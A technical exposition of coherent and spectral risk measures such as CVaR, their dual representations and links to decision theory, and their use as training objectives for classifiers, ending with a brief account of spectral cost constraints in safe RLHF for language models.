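Translation equivariance implies that the weights $q_i$ sum to one. A sure loss of 1 has risk 1, and a sure loss of $-1$ has risk $-1$. The linear function equals $\sum q_i$ at the first and $-\sum q_i$ at the second. It can't exceed $\rho$ at either point, so $\sum q_i \le 1$ and $\sum q_i \ge 1$.

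The converse is easier to prove. Each weighted average satisfies all four axioms, and so does the maximum of several. The maximum is subadditive because choosing the worst weights for $L$ and $M$ separately gives a total at least as large as choosing one set of weights for both.

The mean plus one standard deviation violates only monotonicity, so it too is a maximum over lists of weights that sum to one, but some of the weights are negative. In the earlier example with nine losses of 1 and one loss of 0, the worst list puts 0.133 on each bad prediction and −0.2 on the good one. Because of that negative weight, a computer minimizing this measure can lower it by making the good prediction worse.

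For infinite populations, the theorem requires a mild continuity condition, the Fatou property. Delbaen proved a version under this condition, and Kusuoka (2001) starts from that version in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*.

### The weights behind four measures

Each measure in the table has its own set $Q$. The last two columns show each measure applied to classifier A, whose ten losses were 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0.

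| Measure | Weights the opponent may use | Worst weights for A | Risk of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $q_i = 1/n$ | 0.1 on every case | 0.50 |
| Mean-upper-semideviation, $\kappa = 1$ | $q_i = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \kappa(g_i - \bar g)\right)$ with $0 \le g_i \le 1$ | 0.18 on the two worst, 0.08 on the others | 0.82 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | $q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$ | 0.5 on the two worst | 2.10 |
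| Maximum | any | 1 on the worst | 3.00 |

For CVaR, the opponent puts as much weight as the cap allows on the worst case, then on the next worst, until the weights sum to one. At $\alpha = 0.15$ the cap is two thirds, so the loss of 3.0 gets two thirds of the weight and the loss of 1.2 gets the remaining third. The weighted average is exactly 2.4, the same as the integral.

To derive the weights for the mean-upper-semideviation, we write the average excess above the mean $\bar\ell$ as the largest value of $\frac{1}{n}\sum g_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$ when each $g_i$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The maximum occurs when $g_i = 1$ for losses above the mean and $g_i = 0$ for losses below it. Multiplying by $\kappa$, adding the mean and collecting the terms for each $\ell_i$ gives the formula in the table, where $\bar g$ is the average of the $g_i$. Since $g_i - \bar g$ is never below $-1$, the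 weights cannot be negative as long as $\kappa \le 1$. This is why Vitt and colleagues give the range $0 \le \kappa \le 1$ for coherence.

The mean-upper-semideviation is a mild measure. By the formula, every case has a weight below $2/n$ even at $\kappa = 1$. Since $2/n$ is the cap for CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, the measure never exceeds the average loss of the worse half of the cases. By comparison, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ allows weights up to $20/n$.

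### Distributional robustness

Training a classifier $h$ with a coherent risk measure now means solving

$$\min_h \max_{q \in Q} \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \ell_i(h).$$

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. In *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization*, Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2026) describe it as a compromise between minimising the average loss and guarding against the single worst outcome. DRO leaves open which distributions to guard against, and they trace the answer to the duality theory of coherent risk measures.

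CVaR at level $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the expected loss after any change in the mix of cases that makes no case more than $1/\alpha$ times as common. Suppose again that A's two worst losses belong to a group that makes up 20 per cent of the sample. If the group's share doubles, A's expected loss rises from 0.5 to 0.9. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is slightly higher, at 0.98, because it also covers changes in the mix within the group and outside it.

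The guarantee covers only the kinds of patients that appear in the training data, because any other kind has zero weight in every list, however small $\alpha$ is. Some DRO methods also let the opponent change the patients' features. The worst case is then still a coherent measure, but it measures the loss on all possible patients, so the $n$ observed losses are no longer enough to compute it.

One can also limit $Q$ to distributions near the observed one, as Grechuk and colleagues do, using a divergence to measure how far one distribution is from another. A softer version allows more distant distributions but subtracts from the expected loss a penalty that grows with the divergence. This gives convex risk measures, such as the entropic one, that are not positively homogeneous.

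### A pessimist with linear tastes

Someone who ranks losses by a coherent measure treats a loss of 4 as twice as bad as a loss of 2, but gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. In expected utility theory, by contrast, the probabilities stay fixed and risk aversion comes from the curvature of the utility function.

The difference is largest for small risks. If a loss is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, its root mean square is 1.005, while its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 1.1. If the spread shrinks to a tenth, so that the loss is 0.99 or 1.01, the excess over the mean of 1 falls by a factor of 100 for the root mean square, to 0.00005, but only by a factor of 10 for CVaR, to 0.01. A person who uses CVaR therefore remains averse to small gambles towards which a person with a smooth utility function is almost neutral.

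The closest relative of coherence in economics is the model in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. It describes a person who considers a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and who judges every option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Counting utility as negative loss makes this the highest expected loss over the set. Their proof constructs a function that is monotone, homogeneous and superadditive, and that rises by $c$ when every outcome does, then uses a separation theorem to obtain the probabilities. Apart from the change of sign, these properties are the four axioms of coherence, so decision theory had the core of the dual representation ten years before the 1999 paper. The motive was different, though, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's set represents ignorance of the true probabilities, whereas someone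 can use CVaR to express dislike of large losses even when the probabilities are known exactly.

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep most of the axioms of expected utility, including that preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and monotone. They weaken independence, which requires that if $f$ is better than $g$, mixing both with any third option $h$ in the same proportions preserves that order. They require this only when $h$ is constant, because a varying $h$ can act as a hedge. For example, suppose there are two cases and the risk measure is the maximum loss. The loss $f = (0, 2)$ has risk 2 and $g = (1.5, 1.5)$ has risk 1.5, so $g$ is better. Averaging each with $h = (2, 0)$ gives $(1, 1)$ and $(1.75, 0.75)$, with risks 1 and 1.75. The mixture with $f$ is now better because $h$ is low where $f$ is high.

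Gilboa and Schmeidler also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, a person may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black when a ball is drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of each. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour makes the chance of winning exactly one half, whatever the proportions. Under expected utility, that person must also be indifferent between the coin toss and either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow the person to prefer the coin toss.

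### The complaint about plans

The standard objection to dropping the independence axiom is that people who do so may abandon their own plans. Suppose a hospital has two wards with two patients each. One of the four patients will arrive at random, and the doctor compares classifiers by CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$.

| | Losses in ward 1 | Losses in ward 2 | CVaR over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3 |
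| Classifier D | 4, 0 | 1, 0 | 2.5 |

Before the patient arrives, the doctor prefers D. Once the doctor knows the ward, CVaR is the larger of the two losses in that ward, so C is better in both ward 1 (3 against 4) and ward 2 (0 against 1). The doctor would pay to replace C with D and then pay again to switch back, whichever ward the patient comes from. This cannot happen to someone who minimises expected loss.

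The usual reply is to restrict the set of weights. Weber's *Distribution Invariant Dynamic Risk Measures* describes work that connects consistency over time with a stability condition on the set, and relates it to the multiple-prior theory of Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Roughly, the opponent must be free to combine the ward probabilities from one list with the within-ward probabilities from another. In the example, this freedom turns $Q$ into the set of all lists, so the measure becomes the maximum and C, at 3, beats D, at 4, from the start. The doctor is now consistent but more pessimistic than at first.

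A simpler reply in learning is that someone who fits one classifier for the whole hospital and never revisits the choice makes no later decision that could depart from the original plan. This reply fails if the hospital can later use a different model in each ward.

### Betting prices and distorted probabilities

Peter Walley derived the same mathematics from betting in his 1991 book on imprecise probability. A person's upper prevision $\rho(L)$ for an uncertain payoff $L$ is the lowest price for which the person would agree to pay it out. Walley calls upper previsions coherent if they never exceed the largest possible payoff and are homogeneous and subadditive. The other two axioms of coherent risk follow. Monotonicity, for example, holds because if $L \le M$ in every case, then $L - M$ is never positive, so $\rho(L) \le \rho(M) + \rho(L - M) \le \rho(M)$.

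In Walley's theory, however, one option is better than another only if its expected loss is lower under every distribution in the set (called a credal set in that literature). In the set for CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, classifier A has the lower expected loss under equal weights, but B, whose loss is 0.55 everywhere, has the lower expected loss under weights concentrated on A's two worst cases. Someone following Walley may therefore have no preference between A and B, even though CVaR ranks B first.

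John Quiggin's rank-dependent theory of 1982 takes a third route. It sorts the possible outcomes and lets the weight of each depend on its rank, while keeping a curved utility function. Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 drops the curve, so that all the aversion comes from the weights. For a loss that is never negative, the dual theory replaces the expected loss $\int_0^\infty P(L > y)\,dy$ by

$$\int_0^\infty g\big(P(L > y)\big)\,dy,$$

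where the distortion $g$ rises from 0 to 1 and is concave for a risk-averse person. CVaR has $g(p) = \min(p/\alpha, 1)$, a formula that Kusuoka also derives. At $\alpha = 0.2$, A's 10 per cent chance of a loss above 1.2 counts as 50 per cent. Yaari also weakens independence. His version applies only to losses that put the cases in the same order, which cannot hedge each other.

### Measures that ignore who bears the loss

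The distorted integral is law-invariant, since it depends only on the distribution of the loss. For $n$ equally likely cases, swapping the losses of two cases therefore leaves the risk unchanged, so $Q$ contains every rearrangement of each of its lists.

Vitt and colleagues write that only law-invariant measures are relevant to classification errors, which seems too strong. The larger of two hospitals' average losses is a coherent measure, and it can change if patients in different hospitals swap losses. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, mentions a measure of this type, the larger expected loss under two different distributions, and deliberately leaves it out of his theory. (His formula, written for profits, has a maximum where it needs a minimum.)

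Law invariance lets us compare coherent measures directly with expected utility. One loss dominates another in the first order if its $k$-th worst value is no larger for every $k$, and in the second order if the sum of its $k$ worst values is no larger for every $k$. Second-order dominance means having a CVaR at least as low at every $\alpha$. It also holds exactly when every risk-averse person whose utility decreases in the loss finds the dominating loss at least as good. Föllmer and Weber show that every law-invariant coherent measure assigns the dominating loss no more risk than the other, so these measures never contradict a ranking on which all such people agree.

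VaR can rank a classifier above one that dominates it in the second order. A classifier with a loss of 0.5 on every case dominates A in this sense, because it has the same mean loss and no spread. At $\alpha = 0.2$, however, its VaR is 0.5 and A's is 0.4, so VaR ranks A first. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the lower mean loss and B has the lower CVaR at small $\alpha$. Risk-averse people can reasonably disagree about which is better, and different coherent measures also rank the two differently.

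### Spectral measures and Kusuoka's theorem

Acerbi wanted to know which weighted averages of sorted losses are coherent. Let $\ell_{(1)}$ be the worst loss, $\ell_{(2)}$ the next worst, and so on. The measure

$$M_\phi(L) = \sum_{k=1}^n \phi_k\, \ell_{(k)}$$

is coherent if and only if the weights are non-negative, sum to one and never increase from a worse loss to a milder one. Acerbi called these spectral risk measures and summed up the condition in the rule that a measure is coherent "if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases".

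Subadditivity depends on the order of the weights. If a risk measure on two cases puts all its weight on the smaller loss, the losses $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ each have risk 0, but their sum, $(1, 1)$, has risk 1. VaR fails in the same way because it puts all its weight on one rank and none on the ranks above it.

Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs. Suppose three losses, ordered from worst to best, have weights $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac16$. Their weighted sum equals $\tfrac16$ of the worst loss, plus $\tfrac13$ of the average of the worst two, plus $\tfrac12$ of the mean of all three. In general, the average of the worst $k$ losses has weight $k(\phi_k - \phi_{k+1})$, where $\phi_{n+1} = 0$. These weights are non-negative because the $\phi_k$ never increase.

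Not every law-invariant coherent measure is spectral. Kusuoka proved that, on a population without atoms (one in which no single case has positive probability), the law-invariant coherent measures with the Fatou property are exactly those of the form

$$\rho(L) = \sup_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \int_0^1 \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\, m(d\alpha),$$

where each $m$ is a set of mixing weights over tail fractions, $\mathcal{M}$ is a collection of them, and $\mathrm{CVaR}_0$ stands for the maximum. The supremum is essential. Vitt and colleagues describe the theorem as saying that every such measure is a mixture of CVaRs, which is true only of the spectral ones. The description in *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024), a "worst-case mixture", is accurate.

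The mean-upper-semideviation shows the difference. For $\kappa = 1$ it equals

$$\max_{\alpha}\; \big[(1-\alpha)\,E[L] + \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\big],$$

and the best $\alpha$ is the share of cases above the mean, which changes from one loss to another. For classifier A it is 0.2, which gives $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 2.1 = 0.82$, as in the table.

Kusuoka also showed that a single mixture is enough exactly when the risks of two losses add up whenever both losses put the cases in the same order. The mean-upper-semideviation fails this test. On four cases, $(0, 0, 0, 4)$ has risk 1.75 and $(0, 4, 4, 4)$ has risk 3.75, but their sum $(0, 4, 4, 8)$ has risk 5 instead of 5.5. *On Kusuoka representation of law invariant risk measures* gives an equivalent condition on the dual set, which is that one element must generate all of it. For $n$ equally likely cases, $Q$ must then consist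 of the rearrangements of one list and the weighted averages of those rearrangements.

The collection $\mathcal{M}$ is not unique, since one can always add mixtures that never attain the maximum. In *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, Pichler and Shapiro (2012) proved that every representation reduces to a minimal one, which is unique in a sense they define.

A training set consists entirely of atoms, so Kusuoka's original theorem does not cover it. For equally likely cases the result still holds, and *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces* (2014) shows that some mixture attains the supremum. The result holds because every rearrangement of a list in $Q$ is also in $Q$, and the opponent will use the one that pairs the largest weights with the largest losses. Each list therefore defines a spectral measure, and $\rho$ is the maximum of these measures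 over all the lists in $Q$.

*Kusuoka representations of coherent risk measures in general probability spaces* (2015) shows that the theorem can fail when probabilities are unequal. If two cases have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, two different losses never have the same distribution, so every risk measure is law-invariant, including the one that equals the loss on the first case. For the loss $(0, 1)$ this measure is 0, which is below the mean of 0.6, but no mixture of CVaRs is below the mean. The problem can arise whenever a training set gives its cases unequal weights.

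### Coherence without aversion

Acerbi presents spectral measures as a way to translate any rational investor's aversion to risk into a coherent measure. Coherence alone does not guarantee risk aversion. The mean is coherent but risk-neutral, and the rule that puts all the weight on the easiest patient in the sample is also coherent, though it gives a risk below the mean. Grechuk and colleagues therefore list a separate axiom, aversity, which requires the risk of any non-constant loss to exceed its mean. Law invariance almost guarantees aversity. If $Q$ contains every rearrangement of a list of weights, it also contains their average, which is the list of equal weights, so the risk is at least the mean. Föllmer and Weber note that the risk is strictly higher than the mean for every non-constant loss unless the measure is the mean itself.

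CVaR passes this test but ignores losses below its threshold. If each of A's eight smaller losses rises to 0.4, no patient is better off and the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.74, yet CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ stays at 2.1. Acerbi makes the same point about an investor who also cares about milder outcomes, and recommends a spectral measure with some weight on every rank. A mixture of 90 per cent CVaR and 10 per cent mean does increase, but only from 1.94 to 1.96.

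The axioms also do not pick out one measure. Kusuoka's paper identifies CVaR as the smallest law-invariant coherent measure that is never below VaR at the same $\alpha$, but that matters only to someone who has a reason to start from VaR. Acerbi found that financial arguments provide no natural choice of weights and left them to the investor's attitude. The weights model the decision-maker's risk aversion, which the statistician Thomas Mazzoni separates from measuring the risk of a position as one would measure a temperature.

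Deriving a spectral risk measure from a utility function does not reliably produce a sensible one. *Spectral risk measures and the choice of risk aversion function* (2007) examined two popular families of utility functions and found that exponential utility led to measures with intuitive properties, while power utility could lead to perverse ones. For a classifier, it is more practical to start from CVaR and choose $\alpha$ by how much reweighting of the data the classifier should withstand. In a medical application, for example, setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 protects against any kind of patient becoming up to four times as common.

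## From risk measure to trainable loss, from 2000

Choosing CVaR and a tail fraction tells a computer what to minimise but not how. By definition, CVaR averages the losses beyond VaR, and VaR moves whenever the classifier changes. VaR can also have many local minima, so a search that improves it step by step may stop far from the best classifier. Rockafellar and Uryasev, whose 1999 manuscript appeared in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000, got round this with a formula for CVaR that does not mention VaR:

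$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(L-t)_+\big] \right\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. If $t$ is an insurer's capital, the expression in braces is the cost function that Dhaene and colleagues used to judge mergers, divided by the charge for capital.

### Why the formula works

The sum $t + \mathbb{E}[\max(L-t,0)]/\alpha$ is lowest when $t$ is the VaR. If $t$ rises by a small amount, the first term rises by that amount and the second falls by $P(L>t)/\alpha$ times that amount. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases have losses above $t$, and rises once fewer do. If exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases have losses above the VaR, the second term at that point is their average excess over the VaR, and adding the VaR gives their average loss.

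For classifier A at $\alpha = 0.2$, the expression is $t$ plus half the total excess over $t$:

| $t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total excess | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Value | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Every $t$ from 0.4 to 1.2 gives the minimum of 2.1, and VaR is the left end of this interval.

The slope argument is essentially the proof in the original paper, which assumes a continuous loss distribution. No finite sample has one, and Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, dropped the assumption. A short proof for the general case starts from the integral definition. For any $t$,

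$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha (\mathrm{VaR}_u - t)\,du \;\le\; t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^1 (\mathrm{VaR}_u - t)_+\,du = t + \frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[(L-t)_+\big].$$

Dropping the negative parts and extending the range of integration can only increase the integral. The last step holds because $\mathrm{VaR}_u$, with $u$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, has the same distribution as $L$. Equality holds at $t = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, so the formula also works when the tail is not a whole number of cases. At $\alpha = 0.15$, A's minimum is at $t = 1.2$ and equals $1.2 + 1.8/1.5 = 2.4$, which matches the value from the integral.

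### Training as a linear programme

Since CVaR is a minimum over $t$, minimising it over classifiers means minimising one expression over the classifier and $t$ together. The computer never has to work out which cases are in the tail. With a linear classifier and hinge loss, the problem becomes a linear programme, in which both the objective and the constraints are linear and for which reliable software has existed for decades:

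$$\min_{v,\gamma,t,u}\; t + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i \ge 1 - y_i(v^\top x_i - \gamma) - t,\quad u_i \ge 0,\quad t \ge 0.$$

Each $u_i$ stands for the excess of the $i$-th loss over $t$. The constraints only require it to be at least that large, but the minimisation pushes it down to the excess. (Restricting $t$ to non-negative values costs nothing, because the VaR of a hinge loss is never negative.)

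The mean-upper-semideviation needs a second set of variables $s_i$ for the losses themselves, because their mean $m$ appears in the constraints:

$$\min\; m + \frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i,\quad s_i \ge 1 - y_i(v^\top x_i - \gamma),\quad u_i \ge s_i - m,\quad s_i, u_i \ge 0.$$

The condition $\kappa \le 1$ matters here because the constraints allow $s_i$ to be larger than the true loss. This is harmless as long as overstating a loss can never lower the objective, which the condition guarantees. Suppose instead that $\kappa = 2$ and the best classifier has nine losses of 1 and one of 0. Its true score is $0.9 + 2 \times 0.09 = 1.08$, but setting $s_i = 1$ for the tenth loss lowers the objective to 1, so the programme can report a score below the true one.

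Rockafellar and Uryasev tested their linear programme on a portfolio of large-company shares, small-company shares and government bonds. They assumed normally distributed returns so that they could check the result against the exact CVaR, calculated from the minimum-variance portfolio. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the programme's CVaR was within 3 per cent of the exact value with 1,000 evenly spread scenarios and within 0.2 per cent with 10,000. With 20,000 ordinary random scenarios, it was still 1 per cent off. Runs with 20,000 scenarios took 0.7 minutes on a 300 MHz Pentium II.

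A linear programme grows with the data, since every scenario adds at least one variable. For a second test, on a portfolio of Japanese shares and options, Rockafellar and Uryasev therefore used the slope of the objective to minimise it directly. This keeps the problem the same size however many scenarios there are. Adjusting four positions at once cut the CVaR by about 98 per cent. Most machine learning uses this slope-based method because its data sets are too large for a linear programme.

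### When the training problem is convex

A search that follows the slope is safe if the objective is convex, because then every local minimum is a global one. Suppose each case's loss $\ell_i(w)$ is a convex function of the parameters $w$, as hinge and log loss are for a linear classifier. Take two parameter settings $w'$ and $w''$, and blend them in the proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Writing $L(w)$ for the list of losses at $w$, any monotone and convex risk measure satisfies

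$$\rho\big(L(\lambda w' + (1-\lambda)w'')\big) \le \rho\big(\lambda L(w') + (1-\lambda)L(w'')\big) \le \lambda\rho(L(w')) + (1-\lambda)\rho(L(w'')).$$

The first inequality holds because the blended model's loss on each case is at most the blend of the two losses, and $\rho$ is monotone. The second holds because $\rho$ is convex. VaR can violate the second inequality, and the mean plus one standard deviation can violate the first, which is why Rockafellar warns that this popular safety margin can destroy convexity.

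Adding the standard deviation to the mean loss can make a convex training objective non-convex. One example is a regression with a single weight $w$ and the absolute error as its loss. Nine cases have feature 0 and target 1, so their loss is 1 whatever $w$ is. The tenth has feature 1 and target 0, so its loss is $|w|$. The best weight is therefore 0. But the mean plus one standard deviation is 1.2 at $w = 0$ and only 1 at $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. A convex objective cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The mean-upper-semideviation with $\kappa = 1$ is 0.99 at $w = 0$ and rises in both directions.

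A neural network's training problem remains non-convex, because its losses are not convex in its parameters. The minimisation formula still holds, but the search may end in a local minimum, as it may when the objective is the average loss.

### The risk quadrangle

Other risk measures have formulas of the same kind. Rockafellar and Uryasev organised them in 2013 in a scheme called the risk quadrangle, which Grechuk and colleagues review and extend. The quadrangle connects four numbers that summarise a random quantity $X$. Risk $\mathcal{R}$ is the summary used so far. Deviation $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far $X$ is from being constant, and error $\mathcal{E}$ how far it is from zero. Regret $\mathcal{V}$ measures the distaste for facing a particular mix of losses and gains. They are related by

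$$\mathcal{R}(X) = \min_t\{t + \mathcal{V}(X-t)\}, \qquad \mathcal{D}(X) = \min_t \mathcal{E}(X-t),$$

and risk exceeds deviation by the mean of $X$, just as regret exceeds error. The same values of $t$ solve both minimisations.

| | Quantile version | Mean version |
|---|---|---|
| Best $t$ | VaR | mean |
| Risk | CVaR | mean-upper-semideviation, $\kappa = 1$ |
| Regret | $\frac{1}{\alpha}E[X_+]$ | $E[X] + \max(E[X_+], E[X_-])$ |
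| Error | $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}E[X_+] + E[X_-]$ | $\max(E[X_+], E[X_-])$ |

In the table, $X_-$ is the size of $X$ when $X$ is negative, and zero otherwise. The error in the quantile column comes from quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978 to predict a quantile instead of an average. For classifier A at $\alpha = 0.2$ and $t = 0.4$, this error is $4 \times 0.34 + 0.24 = 1.6$, which equals CVaR minus the mean, $2.1 - 0.5$. Quantile regression had therefore been producing CVaR as a by-product. According to Rockafellar, researchers in that field paid little attention to the minimum error because they wanted the $t$ that attains it.

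The quadrangle also helps to explain why CVaR is so prominent in training. Computers train most easily on an objective that is an average over cases, which requires a regret of the form $E[v(X)]$ for some function $v$. Grechuk and colleagues give the conditions under which such a regret leads to a coherent measure. The graph of $v$ must consist of two straight pieces that meet at zero, with a slope $a$ above 1 for losses and a slope $b$ of at least 0 but below 1 for gains. Working out the minimum over $t$ then gives

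$$\mathcal{R}(L) = b\,E[L] + (1-b)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1-b}{a-b}.$$

CVaR and its mixtures with the mean are the only coherent risk measures that arise this way. The mean-upper-semideviation does not arise this way because its regret contains the larger of two averages.

The quadrangle does not require risk measures to be monotone. Its standard example, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, is not monotone, so using a measure from the quadrangle does not guarantee a convex training problem.

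### Gradients and the top-k loss

To follow the slope, a computer needs the gradient, the list of rates at which the objective changes with each parameter. At the best $t$, a small change in $t$ has no first-order effect, so only the direct effect of the parameters on the losses remains:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i:\,\ell_i > t}\nabla \ell_i .$$

When $\alpha n$ is a whole number $k$ and no losses tie at the threshold, this is the average gradient of the $k$ worst cases. For A at $\alpha = 0.2$, eight of the ten cases do not affect the next step. Any other coherent measure works the same way, with weights from its dual representation.

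When losses tie, the objective has a kink and no single slope at that point. The computer can then break the tie arbitrarily and use the resulting subgradient. *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) gives four lines of code that do the whole calculation for any spectral measure. They compute the losses, sort them, take their weighted sum and differentiate it automatically.

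Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, proposed training on the average of the $k$ largest losses, which Mehta and colleagues identify as CVaR. Setting $\alpha = k/n$ in the minimisation formula gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k \ell_{(j)} = \min_t\left\{t + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i - t)_+\right\},$$

with $\ell_{(1)}$ the largest loss.

### Why small batches give the wrong answer

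Finding the worst cases means computing all $n$ losses at every step, even though 95 per cent of them do not affect the step when $\alpha = 0.05$. ERM needs only a small random batch of cases at each step, because the average loss of a random batch equals the full average in expectation. The same is not true of CVaR. The table gives the batch CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, averaged over all possible batches from classifier A's ten cases.

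| Batch size | Average CVaR of the batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.10 |

The worst fifth of a batch of five is its single largest loss. That loss is 3.0 in half of all such batches, 1.2 in another 28 per cent, and 0.4 or less in the remaining 22 per cent. On average, the batch CVaR never exceeds the CVaR of the full data set, because the full data set is a pool of its batches and the CVaR of pooled data is at least the average of the separate CVaRs.

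The same error affects the gradient. With batches of five, the six worst of the ten cases, starting with the worst, receive average weights of 0.50, 0.28, 0.14, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.004, and the other four receive nothing. These weights never increase as the losses get smaller, so they define a spectral risk measure. Training on small batches therefore still minimises a coherent measure, but one less risk-averse than the designer chose, and with batches of one that measure is the mean.

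Searching over $t$ along with the parameters removes the bias, because the objective is then an average over cases, but the gradient estimates are noisy. At $\alpha = 0.01$ and with $t$ near the VaR, about 99 of every 100 randomly drawn cases contribute nothing to the gradient for the parameters, and the remaining case has a weight of 100. A general spectral measure also needs more thresholds, possibly as many as $n$, because it is a mixture of many CVaRs that each have their own.

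### Better sampling and better steps

One remedy is to draw difficult cases more often. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Levy and colleagues, 2020) turns the worst-case reweighting behind CVaR into a game between two algorithms. A sampler learns to choose cases with high losses, and a learner adjusts the model to reduce the loss on those cases. If the sampler drew cases with exactly the worst-case weights, every draw would give an unbiased gradient without the factor $1/\alpha$. In practice it observes only the losses of the cases it draws, so its estimates of the other losses can be out of date.

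Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, still use uniform batches but limit the bias. For bounded losses, the bias of CVaR on a batch of $m$ cases shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha m}$, so larger data sets don't need larger batches. Mehta and colleagues count this among the methods that give up on reaching the exact minimum in return for steps that need little computation.

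Their own analysis of batch training is more pessimistic, bounding the bias by a constant times $(n-m)/n$, a factor that is still 0.997 for batches of 64 from 20,000 cases. The true bias can be much smaller. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.75, and batches of 64 give 0.746 on average. Heavy tails and a small $\alpha$ increase the bias, because a batch then often misses the cases that contribute most to the CVaR.

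Mehta and colleagues' remedy relies on the order of the losses changing slowly near the solution. Their method starts each round with a full pass over the data, in which it sorts the losses, fixes each case's weight $q_i$ and stores the full weighted gradient $\bar g$ at the current parameters $\bar w$. It then takes many cheap steps. Each step draws one random case and moves against the direction

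$$n q_i\big(\nabla\ell_i(w) - \nabla\ell_i(\bar w)\big) + \bar g$$

(apart from a penalty on large parameters). Averaged over the draw, this equals the full gradient at $w$ with the stored weights. It has little noise while $w$ is close to $\bar w$, because the two gradients in the bracket nearly cancel.

They prove that a version of this method halves the expected distance to its solution in every round. The theorem requires convex losses with bounded and smoothly changing slopes, and the penalty on large parameters. The bound on the number of steps per round grows with $n$ and with the largest weight, so for CVaR it grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. But the theorem applies to a smoothed version of the risk measure, and it requires so much smoothing that it guarantees only limited accuracy for the original one. The main experiments used no smoothing, so the theory doesn't cover their results.

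Those experiments compared CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ with two spectral measures whose weights change more gradually. One was the extremile, here the expected value of the larger of two randomly drawn losses, and the other had weights that grow exponentially with the rank of the loss. On four regression data sets, the new method's error shrank by a roughly constant factor per pass for the extremile and the exponential weights, often much faster than with batch training. For CVaR, the method was no faster than batch training. CVaR's weights jump from zero to their full value at the threshold, so a small change in the order of the losses can move a case between zero and full weight. The order was still changing after 64 passes.

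Mehta and colleagues also trained the last layer of an image classifier on 20,000 photographs from wildlife cameras. Batch training failed to converge. The new method did better, but only after they cut the number of quick steps per round from $n$ to 100, which lost much of the reduction in computation. On test photographs, all the spectral objectives had about the same median loss as ERM. The CVaR classifier controlled the losses beyond the 95th percentile but did worse than the other spectral classifiers over most of the rest of the distribution. The extremile and the exponential weights generally beat ERM throughout. Gradual weights look like the better default unless there is a firm reason to ignore the easier cases, because they were easier to optimise and gave better predictions.

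### Harmful answers from language models

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies spectral weights to training language models from human feedback. In such training, a reward model learns from people's comparisons which answers are helpful, and the language model learns to produce answers with high rewards. An existing method, Safe RLHF, adds a cost model that scores how harmful each answer is, and keeps the average cost below a limit. If most answers are harmless, the average can stay below the limit even when a few are very harmful.

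Chittepu and colleagues compare the model's whole distribution of costs with its distribution before this stage of training. They measure how far the cost has fallen at each quantile, weight these improvements by a chosen spectrum, and require the total to reach a set amount. If no quantile gets worse, the corresponding spectral risk falls by at least that amount. The guarantee weakens accordingly if some quantiles do get worse, because the constraint ignores increases in cost.

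They trained a model with about three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, and used the cost model to judge its answers to test questions.

| Training | Share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| Before human feedback | 0.55 |
| Safe RLHF (average cost) | 0.93 |
| New method, VaR weight | 0.88 |
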